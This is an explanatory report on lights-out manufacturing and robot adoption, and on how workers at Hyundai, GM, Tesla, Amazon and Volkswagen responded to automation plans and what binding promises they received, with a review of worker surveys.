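# Lights-out manufacturing and displaced workers: how factory employees receive automation announcements, and what they have been promised

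## What is a lights-out factory, and how many exist?

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant that makes goods with no workers on the floor. The term also covers a single shift or section of a plant that runs this way. Because machines can work in the dark, the owner can switch off the lights and often the heating too. Manufacturers have tried to build such plants since at least 1980, and for almost as long their employees have wondered what would happen to them. That depends partly on how much of a plant actually runs unattended, and partly on what the employer has committed to do for workers it no longer needs.

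The term "lights-out factory" has strict and loose definitions. Tracy (2016), in *Lights out manufacturing and its impact on society*, uses it only for production in which machines are entirely self-sufficient, which excludes plants where even a few people look after the robots. Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, applies it to factories that need "minimal human intervention". Tracy's definition rules out nearly all the famous examples, including some of his own.

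### What has to happen without people

Some machine shops run unattended overnight. Daryl Edwards, a former plant manager, told Manufacturing Dive about a client whose operators start the computer-controlled cutting (CNC) machines in the last hour or two of a shift, then go home and leave them running unsupervised until morning. Seisanzai Japan describes a similar split at the machine-tool maker Okuma, where operators make small batches by day and robots machine medium-sized batches by night.

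Machines can run unattended only while material keeps arriving. A lathe that runs out of metal at nine in the evening stands idle until the day shift. Loading is fairly simple when blanks sit in a known position, but much harder when small parts lie loose in a heap. Assembly Magazine reports that a camera-guided robot picks such parts from a feeder at the Philips shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands.

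The next step is machining or assembly. Cutting metal is repetitive, but tools wear, shavings pile up and coolant runs low, so Tracy's checklist for unattended running covers chips and coolant as well as machine reliability and preventive maintenance. Assembly requires finer handling. In *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, Markoff (2012) describes watching a robot arm at Drachten put three exact bends in two connector wires and slip them into holes almost too small to see. Cloth is harder to handle than wire, though garment factories in China are trying out robots on it. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that too much force distorts the fabric and too little fails to grip it.

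An operator also inspects parts and carries them to the next station. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, has automated both tasks at its robot factories, where finished robots travel automatically to a test area and run continuously before shipping. At Constellation Brands' brewery in Mexico, about 70 laser-guided vehicles do work that would otherwise take 250 forklifts, according to a company executive whom Tracy cites.

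Recovering from faults is the hardest part. If a line has fifty stations and each jams once in 10,000 cycles, the line jams about once in 200 cycles. At five seconds per product, it stops roughly every seventeen minutes. A person clears a typical jam in moments. Tracy warns that with nobody on site, a machine failure can mean long downtime and huge losses. Designers can build in sensors, spare tools and automatic restarts, but only for the faults they foresee.

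So people stay on to do the rest. Stephanie Scearce of the Georgia Association of Manufacturers told Manufacturing Dive that they maintain, program and troubleshoot the equipment. They usually also handle quality control and set-up for new products, though the tasks that need people change over time. When FANUC gathered its machining into one new factory in 2024, it automated some of the set-up, including changing the jaws that hold a workpiece in a lathe.

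### Plants that lasted and plants that did not

FANUC is the example almost everyone gives. Tracy describes a complex of 22 factories and cites a 2003 CNN report that its robots could go unsupervised for as long as 30 days. Manufacturing Dive puts output at 50 robots per 24 hours, but *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, a notice from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics, gives about 8,000 a month. The Manufacturing Dive figure is either old or covers a single building.

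FANUC's own account of its factories is more modest than their reputation. The company describes "long hours of continuous unmanned machining" at its headquarters, and robots carry out every process at its servo-amplifier factories. But at its Tsukuba site, many cobots (robot arms designed to work beside people without a safety cage) assemble spindles alongside human workers. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, reports that four workers per shift supervise one plant at Oshino. Making its own robots and controls has probably helped FANUC sustain this level of automation for so long, because its engineers can adapt the product and the production line to each other.

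Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* reports that the Drachten plant has 1,500 employees, who make close to eight million shavers a year. The plant is usually described as having 128 robots and nine people, but those nine are only a small fraction of its workforce. Tilley calls them production workers, while Lux Research's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* calls them quality assurance workers.

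Philips' line has lasted because it can adapt to new products. Assembly Magazine quotes its robot supplier, Adept, as saying that a new product requires no new hardware, only a few minutes to teach the system the new parts. Adept has an interest in saying this, but the contrast with IBM's plant in Texas supports the point that adaptability matters. IBM built the plant in 1980 to assemble computer keyboards without people. According to Lux Research, IBM shut it down because its fixed tooling could not handle variations in the product.

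According to Tracy, General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1982. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, hoped that robots would do away with a cautious bureaucracy and match the efficiency of Japanese rivals. By 1988 the New York Times was describing heavy reliance on automated lines as a disappointment across industry, and in 1992 it ran what amounted to an obituary for the Saginaw plant, which never ran lights-out. Tracy treats the plant as a case of automation that brought more problems than benefits, but he doesn't offer a detailed engineering diagnosis.

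Tesla repeated a version of this in 2018, when it was struggling to raise output of its Model 3 car. Elon Musk blamed "excessive automation" and said humans were underrated. Tesla replaced some robots with people, which Lux Research says fixed some quality problems. The company retreated from the design of one line but not from automation in general. Manufacturing Dive cites a company figure of 90% automation at Tesla's Nevada plant.

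Technical success does not guarantee that a plant will stay open, either. From the early 1990s, General Electric ran a Virginia light-bulb factory that made more than 10,000 bulbs an hour with a handful of maintenance workers. The company closed it in 2010.

The number of lights-out factories depends on the definition. If the whole site must be empty, neither FANUC nor Philips qualifies, and Manufacturing Dive found no fully automated plant in the United States. If one unattended shift is enough, any machine shop that runs its lathes unattended overnight counts. Edwards says most American manufacturers are taking this second route and extending unattended operation step by step. Their buildings were designed for people, whereas many of the Chinese and Japanese plants were purpose-built for new products.

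### Five million robots, and a few thousand humanoids

The available statistics count robots, not lights-out factories. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in September 2026, puts the working stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China, almost 38,500 in the United States and 36,219 in Japan. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026. Most of this growth is little evidence of factories running without workers, because the statistics count a welding robot the same way whether or not people work alongside it.

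Humanoid robots are general-purpose machines with a human-like body, meant to work in places built for people. They could in principle take over the jobs that ordinary automation cannot do, but few of them work in factories yet. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the International Federation of Robotics' first count of sales for industrial and professional use, covering 2025. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of the buyers were research institutions or companies using the robots to generate data for training AI. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of them in their plants.

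Humanoid robot shipments have since jumped, but the counts differ. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm IDC of close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, about 70% of which went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) counts just over 22,000, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone.

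Smart Analytics Global's estimate also conflicts with Counterpoint's on how humanoid robots are used. It assigns more than 70% of 19,100 shipments to "industrial and commercial" applications, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). That category is wider than factory work, but this alone doesn't explain the gap, because Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, logistics and customer service add up to only 37%. Perhaps Smart Analytics Global counts paid performances or data collection as commercial use.

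Counterpoint's breakdown is the most useful here because it separates manufacturing from everything else. Its figures imply that companies shipped about 2,900 humanoids to manufacturers in six months. If manufacturers received the same share of the 50,000 shipments Counterpoint expects in 2026, they would get about 6,500 that year. A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore several thousand humanoids in factories worldwide, with an unknown number still on trial. Ordinary industrial robots outnumber them by roughly a thousand to one.

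The robots do a narrow range of work. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired the robots, Sellers reports. Agility Robotics' Digit moved about 25,000 plastic totes at sites of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. That implies about 500 errors, which nobody would be there to correct in a dark factory.

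Speed and cost are obstacles too. A BMW logistics executive conceded in August 2026 that the humanoids were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center doubts that many repetitive jobs need a humanoid, since simpler machines can do them more cheaply. Many current applications also still need a human operator at a remote control, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

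None of this reliably predicts the situation in 2028. Counterpoint reports that groups of AGIBOT robots are already working on electronics and car-parts lines. The Chinese maker UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. But the forecasting firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Tesla, which has just begun building its Optimus humanoid on a production line, does not plan to sell it to other companies until around the end of 2027.

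### How jobs go, and what an employer can promise

A factory can cut jobs through layoffs or attrition. In a layoff, workers lose their jobs because the work has been automated, moved or ended, not because of their conduct, and they are called displaced workers. Under attrition, the employer dismisses nobody but stops replacing people who retire or leave. A plant of 1,000 that loses 10% of its staff each year and hires nobody has 729 workers after three years. Attrition works fastest in jobs that people already tend to quit, and these are the entry-level, repetitive and physically demanding jobs that Scearce expects automation to replace.

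Employers can also use automation to avoid hiring. Edwards' client gets a night's output without a night shift. No one there is dismissed, and the operators are pleased because they prefer working days. People who would have applied for the night jobs lose out without knowing it.

Companies that announce new robots often don't say which of these will happen. When Foxconn, which makes Apple's iPhone, planned to install more than a million robots, it did not disclose how many workers they would displace or when, according to *Skilled Work Without the Worker*, Truthout's reprint of Markoff's article.

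What an employer can offer in return varies a good deal in value.

| Promise | What the employer undertakes | What the worker still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To warn workers a set time before their jobs end | Everything after that date |
| Severance | To pay a sum on departure, often tied to length of service | A long search, or lower pay in the next job |
| Retraining | To teach new skills | Finishing the course with no job to go to |
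| Job guarantee | Not to lay off a defined group, for a fixed period or for life | Expiry of the term, or the employer's insolvency |
| Income guarantee | To keep paying some or all of a wage when the work runs out | Limits on the amount or the duration |
| Share of the gains | To pass on part of what automation saves or earns | Gains that prove small, or that the employer alone calculates |

Alex Shikany of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, told Manufacturing Dive that there would be no wholesale shift to dark factories within five years. This is a forecast, and nobody owes anyone anything if it proves wrong. He also said that the industry's focus should be on "upskilling and reskilling, not replacement". This is a reassurance to workers, but it names no worker, sum or date, and a trade group could not bind its members to it. GE's *More Robots More Jobs* reports another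 reassurance from Rick Schneider, president of FANUC America, which sells robots. He argued that American companies should buy robots to keep more people in work, and he may be right about some plants.

A binding commitment is a promise to named people, with stated amounts and dates, that a court, an arbitrator or a union can enforce. An agreement would qualify if it gave each of 240 listed employees twelve weeks of paid training from 1 March, followed by a post at the same grade, and allowed the union to take the company to arbitration if it did not provide the posts. A general statement such as "We will retrain our people" does not qualify because it lacks names, amounts and dates.

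## What have companies told factory workers, and how have workers answered?

Since 2025, Hyundai Motor, General Motors, Tesla and Amazon have all announced or drawn up plans to give robots work that people now do. None gave the affected workers a job guarantee. Hyundai's workers went on strike for one, General Motors' local union filed complaints, and some of Tesla's workers balked at helping to train a robot. Amazon's warehouse workers could learn of its plans from a newspaper report.

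### Hyundai: a strike over robots that had not arrived

Hyundai is South Korea's largest carmaker and owns Boston Dynamics, the American developer of the Atlas humanoid robot. In January 2026 its parent group announced that Atlas robots would start work in 2028 at its plant near Savannah, Georgia. Pearl (2026), citing CNBC in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, reports that they will begin with sequencing, which means putting small parts in the order the assembly line needs them. By 2030 Hyundai wants them to carry heavy loads and do repetitive and more complex work.

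The strongest objections came from South Korea, where Hyundai had not yet scheduled any robots. But the group intends to start with Georgia and then extend Atlas to its major production lines at home and abroad (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). In January the South Korean union, a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, had already warned that no Atlas robot would enter a workplace without its agreement.

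When the yearly wage talks opened in May, the union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". According to Lee, it wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen anyone's conditions. Stan (2026) reports in *Hyundai robot strike* that the union also wanted a say in how AI and automation are introduced on the production line.

Two other demands also concerned robots, though they resemble ordinary pay bargaining. The first was to replace hourly wages with salaries, which would protect workers' income if robots took over some of their tasks. An hourly worker whose week fell from 40 hours to 32 would lose a fifth of their basic pay. The union's second demand was to raise the retirement age from 60 to 65. Pearl suggests that the union expected Hyundai to shrink its workforce through retirements rather than mass layoffs. That would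 explain the demand, because if the age rose in one step, nobody would reach it for five years and attrition would slow considerably.

The union also asked for a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. Lee puts the total at more than 3 trillion won ($1.94 billion), which is about $48,000 each if shared equally among some 40,000 members. Pearl, citing Bloomberg, says this demand became more serious because the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had just paid very large bonuses. Because the strike that followed was about profits as well as robots, its size is a poor measure of how much workers feared Atlas.

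On 24 June the members voted to authorise a strike, with more than 86% in favour according to Lee and 92% according to Stan. Both figures can be right if the first is a share of all members and the second a share of the votes cast. The next day a state mediation committee suspended its efforts, which gave the union the legal right to strike. In July workers on both shifts began leaving two hours early. On 21 August they stopped for a whole day, for the first time in ten years.

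The union struck for 60 hours in all, halting about 120 hours of production across the two shifts, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). That article, from the Yonhap news agency, also incorrectly gives the union's membership as 400,000, when it is about 39,600.

Industry sources estimate that Hyundai lost around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives a lower estimate of just over 1 trillion won. The higher estimate fits the vehicle count better because it implies a plausible average price of about 42 million won ($30,000) per car, whereas the lower one implies about $13,000.

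The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, 111 days after their first meeting. The fullest list of terms is in Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*. Monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won ($72). Workers also get a bonus of four times monthly pay plus 12.7 million won (about $9,200), 15 company shares and some smaller benefits. Three further terms bear on jobs or on the union's strength:

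- Hyundai will hire 500 production workers between the second half of 2027 and the end of 2028.
- Hyundai will raise the retirement age if the law changes, without extending the "wage peak" system, under which Korean employers cut the pay of older staff in their last years.
- Hyundai will withdraw its requests to seize assets in connection with damages claims it had brought against the union.

Hyundai also agreed to share information on new projects "transparently" and to respond jointly with the union to changes in the industry. In the same statement, management and the union agreed that robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) were essential to the company's competitiveness and survival.

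The reported terms don't rule out layoffs for any group or period. They also don't include a switch from wages to salaries or a right to refuse a robot. Information about new projects has some value to a union that can strike, because it gives members time to prepare. But Hyundai could keep its promise to share that information and still replace workers with Atlas, as long as it told the union well in advance which jobs the robot would take.

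The 500 hires are the firmest of the employment terms because they come with a number and dates. Lee's August article presents them as a way to ease fears of job losses. But they amount to about 1.3% of the union's membership, and the jobs are for people who do not yet work at Hyundai. They also do not stop the workforce from shrinking. If members were spread evenly over a 35-year career, about 1,100 would retire each year, or 1,700 during the eighteen-month hiring programme, and the 500 recruits would replace fewer than a third of them.

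The retirement clause could do more for current workers, but Hyundai owes nothing under it unless the South Korean legislature changes the retirement age.

Members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.55% of the votes cast. The Korea Times' *Unionized workers at Hyundai Motor accept wage deal* (2026) gives the same share of 31,166 voters, and Choi reports 19,183 votes for, 11,914 against and 69 invalid. Another 8,472 members did not vote, so 48% of all members voted for the deal. The count doesn't show whether opponents objected to the missing job guarantee, the pay or something else.

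Pearl thinks the union may have given in too early by asking for a cushion against the robots instead of opposing them. He thinks it might do better to wait, because Atlas could perform poorly in Georgia and leave the workers in a stronger position. But if Atlas succeeds, the union will be negotiating with a company that has a tested alternative to its members and will lose less money in a strike. Bargaining in 2026, while Hyundai still needed every shift, was probably the better choice, even though it won more money than job security.

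### Factory Zero: 50 cobots and more than 1,000 people laid off

General Motors already had robots on the line at Factory Zero in Detroit when the dispute became public. GM rebuilt the plant several years ago to make only electric vehicles. In June 2026, the trade paper Crain's Detroit Business reported that the company had installed about 50 cobots (collaborative robots) there. According to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant*, which draws on that report, the machines come from FANUC and help attach body panels and other parts.

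Meanwhile, many of the plant's workers were laid off, though reports differ on how many. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that 1,300 people were still out of work after a March layoff that was supposed to be temporary. James Cotton, who leads the plant's union branch, United Auto Workers (UAW) Local 22, told The Detroit News that more than 1,000 members were "laid off indefinitely". Carscoops also reports more than 1,000 layoffs but links them to cuts that GM made in October 2025. The figures may describe two rounds of layoffs that partly overlap, so adding them together could count some workers twice.

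Cotton said the cobots are taking his members' jobs. He said members were "disgusted" by the growing number of machines and argued that GM could have called some people back instead of installing the cobots. He was also concerned about the safety of robots working so close to people.

GM's spokesman, Kevin Kelly, confirmed that the company had recently added dozens of the units and described them as part of a wider push for advanced technology. The company cited better safety and ergonomics, and keeping operations "flexible and competitive". Those reasons may well be genuine, since holding a body panel in place hundreds of times a shift is hard on the shoulders. But the statement doesn't address Cotton's question of whether the people at home will return. In the published accounts, GM makes them no promises. It gives no recall date, offers no retraining and does not undertake to keep cobots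 from filling their posts.

The cobots cannot have caused most of the layoffs. Even if each of the 50 cobots replaced one worker on each of two shifts, they would replace 100 people, less than a tenth of those laid off. Weak demand for electric vehicles is a far better explanation. American sales fell short of GM's plans, and the company cut shifts and paused production at Factory Zero several times.

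Cotton has a stronger case about what happens next. When demand recovers, GM will decide how many people to recall, and a line with 50 cobots will need fewer of them. The company could leave some workers off the recall list without dismissing anyone, and each of them would find it hard to prove that a robot was the reason. A pause in production is also a convenient time to install equipment, so layoffs and automation can easily coincide even when the reasons for them differ.

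The union responded by filing grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken the labour contract. An unsettled grievance can usually go to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides, but the arbitrator can enforce only what the contract contains. The current contract has a passage on the "Implementation of Advanced Technologies". Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, told Crain's that the union would have to deal with this language more forcefully than it has so far. The next full negotiation is in 2028, and the UAW's president, Shawn Fain, already calls mass automation a "profound threat".

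Masters also said that the labour needed to build a vehicle has fallen by roughly 50 to 70% since the 1980s. Most of that reduction came in small steps like the addition of these 50 cobots, and few of those steps made the news. Factory Zero did because people could see the robots arrive while their colleagues were still at home.

### Tesla: workers asked to train the robot

Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars, and production ended in early May. CBS News' *Tesla will end Model S and X production* reports that the company would use the freed space at its Fremont, California, factory to mass-produce the Optimus humanoid, while continuing to build the Model 3 and Model Y there.

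Workers on that line did not necessarily lose their jobs when production ended. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and X to the robot programme, along with dozens more from the Model Y. For those who moved, this was clearly better than a layoff, but it was a staffing decision that Tesla can reverse. Lambert does not say how many people from the old line were moved, or report any commitment on their pay or how long the new jobs would last.

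In January Tesla asked workers at its plants in Texas and California to wear suits with motion sensors while they did their normal jobs, according to Sky TG24's *Protesta dei lavoratori Tesla contro l'addestramento dei robot Optimus* (2026), an Italian summary of an investigation by the technology publication The Information. The suits would record how workers reach, grip and turn, and Tesla would use the recordings to train the AI that controls its Optimus robot, so that the robot could copy the movements. Jacobs, in *Tesla's Austin Gigafactory becomes a training site for Optimus robots*, describes managers briefing the Texas workforce about such plans at a town hall meeting. Tesla later made a similar request at its plant in Grünheide, according to *Germany: at Tesla, the "Optimus" project could further escalate labor tensions*.

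Many of the American workers did not like it. Sky TG24 reports that several employees expressed discontent strongly enough that management changed its approach. il Giornale's *Tesla allena i robot con gli operai, sale la rivolta* (2026) refers to a growing revolt in its headline and claims that the workers refused any involvement. Sky TG24's account is safer to rely on because it gives more details and attributes them to The Information, while il Giornale cites only "a report". Neither describes a strike, a petition or a formal complaint.

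Tesla responded by hiring people whose only job is to produce training data. It moved most of the recording off the working lines to separate areas, where the new staff wear camera helmets, suits and sensor gloves and act out assembly and sorting tasks. The company also installed cameras inside the plants to observe operations.

The workers changed how Tesla collects its data, but Tesla still collects it. Their refusal had limited force because Tesla can hire other people to make similar recordings in a side room, whereas a Hyundai worwho walks out stops a car from being finished that day. Tesla's American factory workers also have no union contract, so they could not take anything managers told them about the programme to an arbitrator. They gained an end to most of the friction on the line itself, but that depends on Tesla keeping the present arrangement.

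For now, Optimus is little competition for factory workers. Lambert, also citing The Information, reports that Tesla was building several hundred a week by August and that managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by year's end. Most of the robots are used for testing, training and data collection. The few that work in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and their hands break. The Model S and X workers lost their line because Tesla stopped making those cars, and no robot had taken over their work. Their colleagues' worry about the suits was about the future, and Tesla's stated aim for the robot gives them good reason for it.

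### Optional work and "universal high income"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answers people who fear that future with a version of the abundance promise, the claim that automation will make goods so plentiful that everyone will be better off, including those who lose their jobs. His promise is much grander than anything Tesla has offered its employees.

When Elon Musk introduced Tesla's Optimus robot in 2021, he claimed that it would make manual work a choice instead of a necessity, according to Newsring's *Tesla folosește angajați pentru a învăța robotul Optimus să meargă ca oamenii* (2026). The Optimus on stage was a person in a costume. Musk added that the world would eventually need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but not yet, because the robot did not yet work.

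At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2024, he went further and predicted a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. In October 2025, responding on X to news of Amazon's plans for its warehouses, he wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs and that "working will be optional, like growing your own vegetables".

No Tesla plan pays for any of this. The reported plans for Fremont and for selling Optimus set aside no money for displaced workers, at Tesla or elsewhere. The company's Master Plan Part IV, published in September 2025, has "sustainable abundance" as its theme but includes no fund, list of recipients or date. A single carmaker could not afford to provide an income for everyone in any case, so a government would have to raise and distribute the money. Musk's statements are therefore best understood as forecasts about the whole economy. Even if they come true, they do not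 oblige Tesla to pay a Fremont assembler anything in the meantime.

Tesla can write precise terms when it chooses to. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a pay plan that grants Musk a set number of shares as the company reaches specific targets, including the delivery of a million robots.

More recently Musk has promised jobs as well as leisure. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, sets Musk's prediction that a billion humanoids will outproduce humanity within a decade beside his pledge of tens of thousands of new jobs building them in Austin, Texas. Both could come true in sequence, since people have to build the first robots, though Phillips calls them a contradiction. But if the prediction is right, the robots will be able to do the Austin jobs too, perhaps before many of the workers hired have paid off a house.

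### Amazon: jobs that nobody will be hired to do

Karen Weise of The New York Times described Amazon's internal documents on automation in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots* (2025). The plans concern warehouses rather than factories, but the documents are a rare record of how a large employer discussed automation in private.

Amazon's automation team expected that by 2027 the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States. That would save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Executives told the board that they hoped to keep the American workforce from growing even as Amazon sold twice as many products by 2033. Weise reports that the company would then avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

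The 600,000 are mostly future hires that Amazon would not make, so the headline's word "replace" can mislead. The number also depends on a forecast of sales eight years ahead. But individual sites could lose existing jobs. According to the documents, a warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, which employed about 4,000 people, could have up to 1,200 fewer after a refit while handling 10% more items. Amazon expected to reach the lower number largely through attrition, which is quick in warehouse work because many people leave every year. Amazon told the newspaper that the final number could still change.

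The documents also discussed avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" in favour of "advanced technology", and using "cobot" instead of "robot" because it implies collaboration with people. To improve Amazon's image as a "good corporate citizen", they discussed taking part in more community events, such as parades and toy collections, in places that might lose jobs.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. It denied telling executives to avoid particular words and said its community work was unrelated to automation. It also noted that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. These objections have some merit. A team that builds robots has an incentive to forecast large savings from them, and a suggestion in a planning document is not an instruction. But seasonal jobs last for weeks, so they don't contradict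 a plan to limit permanent staff.

The machines at Factory Zero qualify as "cobots," a technical term for robots that are safe to work beside. Workers can't learn anything about staffing from the term, because a robot that is safe to work beside can still take over a person's job. GM's phrase "flexible and competitive" is also accurate, but workers can't tell from it how many people the company will recall.

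Amazon had made no announcement to its warehouse workers, so they had little to respond to, and most of them have no union contract under which to complain. The people Amazon would otherwise have hired cannot organise, because they don't know they would have been hired. The same is true of the people who would have worked nights at Edwards' client.

### A promise with a date on it

Toyota's latest announcement is closer to the usual pattern than to a firm commitment. *Toyota veut installer 400.000 robots dans ses usines* (Olivier, 2026) reports that the company plans to install 400,000 robots in its factories from 2028 while keeping human workers. Toyota employees are already helping to train a humanoid called ELEY, which will work alongside them. *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) reports that executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima has set a goal of "coexistence"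 between people and robots. A plant could meet that goal with 50 workers and 1,000 robots, or with 1,000 workers and 50 robots. Toyota has not disclosed how many of the robots will be humanoids or which jobs it will leave to people.

Volkswagen made a firmer promise in its December 2024 agreement with the German metalworkers' union IG Metall. The company said it would cut more than 35,000 jobs at its German sites by 2030, but it ruled out compulsory redundancies until the end of that year. The cuts therefore have to come through early retirement, voluntary departures and other forms of attrition. The promise counts as a job guarantee because it covers a defined workforce for a fixed period and is part of a collective agreement that the union can enforce.

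Volkswagen's main reasons for the job cuts were high costs and weak demand, not automation. But workers face much the same risk whether they lose their jobs to robots or to falling sales, and a carmaker could sign similar terms when it automates. Volkswagen's workers staged large strikes before the deal, and they gave up pay rises and part of their bonuses in return for the guarantee. Only three months earlier, Volkswagen had cancelled a previous guarantee that dated from the 1990s, so even a promise of this kind is good only for its term.

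| Case | What the company planned | What it promised workers | Who could enforce the promise | What the workers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, 2026 | Atlas humanoids in Georgia from 2028, other plants later | Information on new projects; 500 hires by the end of 2028; later retirement if the law changes; no job guarantee | The union, for the hires and the information; the retirement clause has no effect unless lawmakers act | Struck for 60 hours, then approved the deal with 61.55% of votes |
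| GM Factory Zero, 2026 | About 50 cobots, with more than 1,000 workers laid off | Nothing specific; GM cited safety, ergonomics and competitiveness | An arbitrator, but only for what the existing contract covers | The local union filed grievances and objected publicly |
| Tesla (United States), 2026 | Optimus production in place of the Model S and X; recording workers to train the robot | Transfers for some workers, with no known guarantee; Musk's forecasts of optional work and high incomes | Nobody | Some objected to the sensor suits, and Tesla moved most recording elsewhere |
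| Amazon warehouses, 2025 | Internal plans to avoid more than 160,000 hires by 2027 | Nothing in the reported plans | Nobody | No organised response comparable to Hyundai's |
| Volkswagen (Germany), 2024, for comparison | More than 35,000 job cuts by 2030, mainly because of costs and demand | No compulsory redundancies until the end of 2030 | The union, under a collective agreement | Struck, then accepted lower pay in return for the guarantee |

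## What do surveys and experiments show about workers' views of automation?

Unlike Hyundai's workers, most factory workers never get to vote on a robot, so polls are the main record of their views. But few pollsters report factory workers' answers separately, and even fewer ask about a particular machine in a particular plant.

It also matters who pays for a poll. Industrial News' *European workers embrace automation as cobot optimism rises* reports that 84% of employees feel positive about robots, but the figure comes from Universal Robots, which makes cobots. Assembly Magazine describes a similarly positive survey by the organiser of a robotics trade fair. In that survey, 69% of US workers agreed that robots help manufacturers cope with a labour shortage, though workers could agree with that and still fear for their own jobs.

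### Job loss, gains and trust in the newest polls

In late summer 2025, the payroll company ADP surveyed more than 39,000 people in 36 markets, the largest recent survey to report results for factory workers separately. Fortune (2026) reports that 12% of manufacturing workers with repetitive tasks felt confident that their jobs were secure, compared with 16% in transport and warehousing and 22% of all workers. An earlier Fortune (2026) article on the same survey gives 18% for employees in any industry who manage nobody, so some of the factory workers' insecurity may come from being at the bottom of an organisation.

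ADP Research writes of workers who "strongly agreed" that their jobs were safe, which suggests that the 12% leaves out anyone who merely agreed, so the figure does not show that the other 88% expect to be replaced. The measure also covers insecurity from any cause, such as that of a machine operator who expects the plant to close for lack of orders.

Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But the survey covers every occupation, and office workers worried about AI could account for much of the rise.

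People inside the industry can sound far more optimistic. According to IndustryWeek's *Survey*, which covered more than 1,000 North American manufacturing employees, 90% of manufacturing professionals are optimistic about the industry's future. Its sponsors included Xometry, an online marketplace for manufactured parts. Among shop-floor workers who would recommend a career in manufacturing, 36% gave the chance to work with AI, automation and other advanced technology as a reason. That figure excludes workers who would not recommend the career. Respondents could also be optimistic about the industry while expecting it to employ far fewer people.

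The Manufacturing Institute's *New Study from PwC, MI Finds Frontline Leaders Play a Key Role* (2026) reports that 62% of frontline workers are sceptical of AI and 24% are excited about it. But the survey's respondents were just over 100 manufacturing managers, so these figures reflect managers' impressions of their staff.

Few manual workers seem to expect much benefit from automation. In Britain, 6% of repetitive-task workers strongly agreed that AI would benefit their role, compared with 27% of knowledge workers, according to ADP's *Nearly half of UK workers now use AI at least weekly*. An American survey by the Pittsburgh Robotics Network, an industry group, had similar results. Digital Commerce 360 reports that 53% of its respondents thought robotics could lower household incomes, while graduates and people on higher incomes were more likely to expect long-term benefits.

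In a poll by the careers site Resume Now, 59% of workers expected businesses to use AI to cut jobs and costs, and 48% expected them to use it to improve productivity and collaboration (Trade and Industry Development, *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs*).

The best recent figures on trust come from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which has a stake in the results. Its *New Polling* reports that unions are the only institution more people trust than distrust on AI, by 26 points. Political independents ranked employers second, ahead of both parties. Only 7% of workers said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors them, and 70% said it had not. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample size as 1,588. The federation calls trust in unions overwhelming, but *Voters trust unions over corporations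 to deal with AI*, in the labour-friendly newspaper People's World, acknowledges that the share who trust them is below half. None of these figures is for factory workers alone.

Union membership may reduce workers' fear of automation. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a Norwegian study, found that union members were less likely than other employees to expect a smart machine to replace some of their tasks. It attributes this to the partial protection that membership gives their jobs and conditions. Another possible explanation is that unions are strongest where jobs were already safer.

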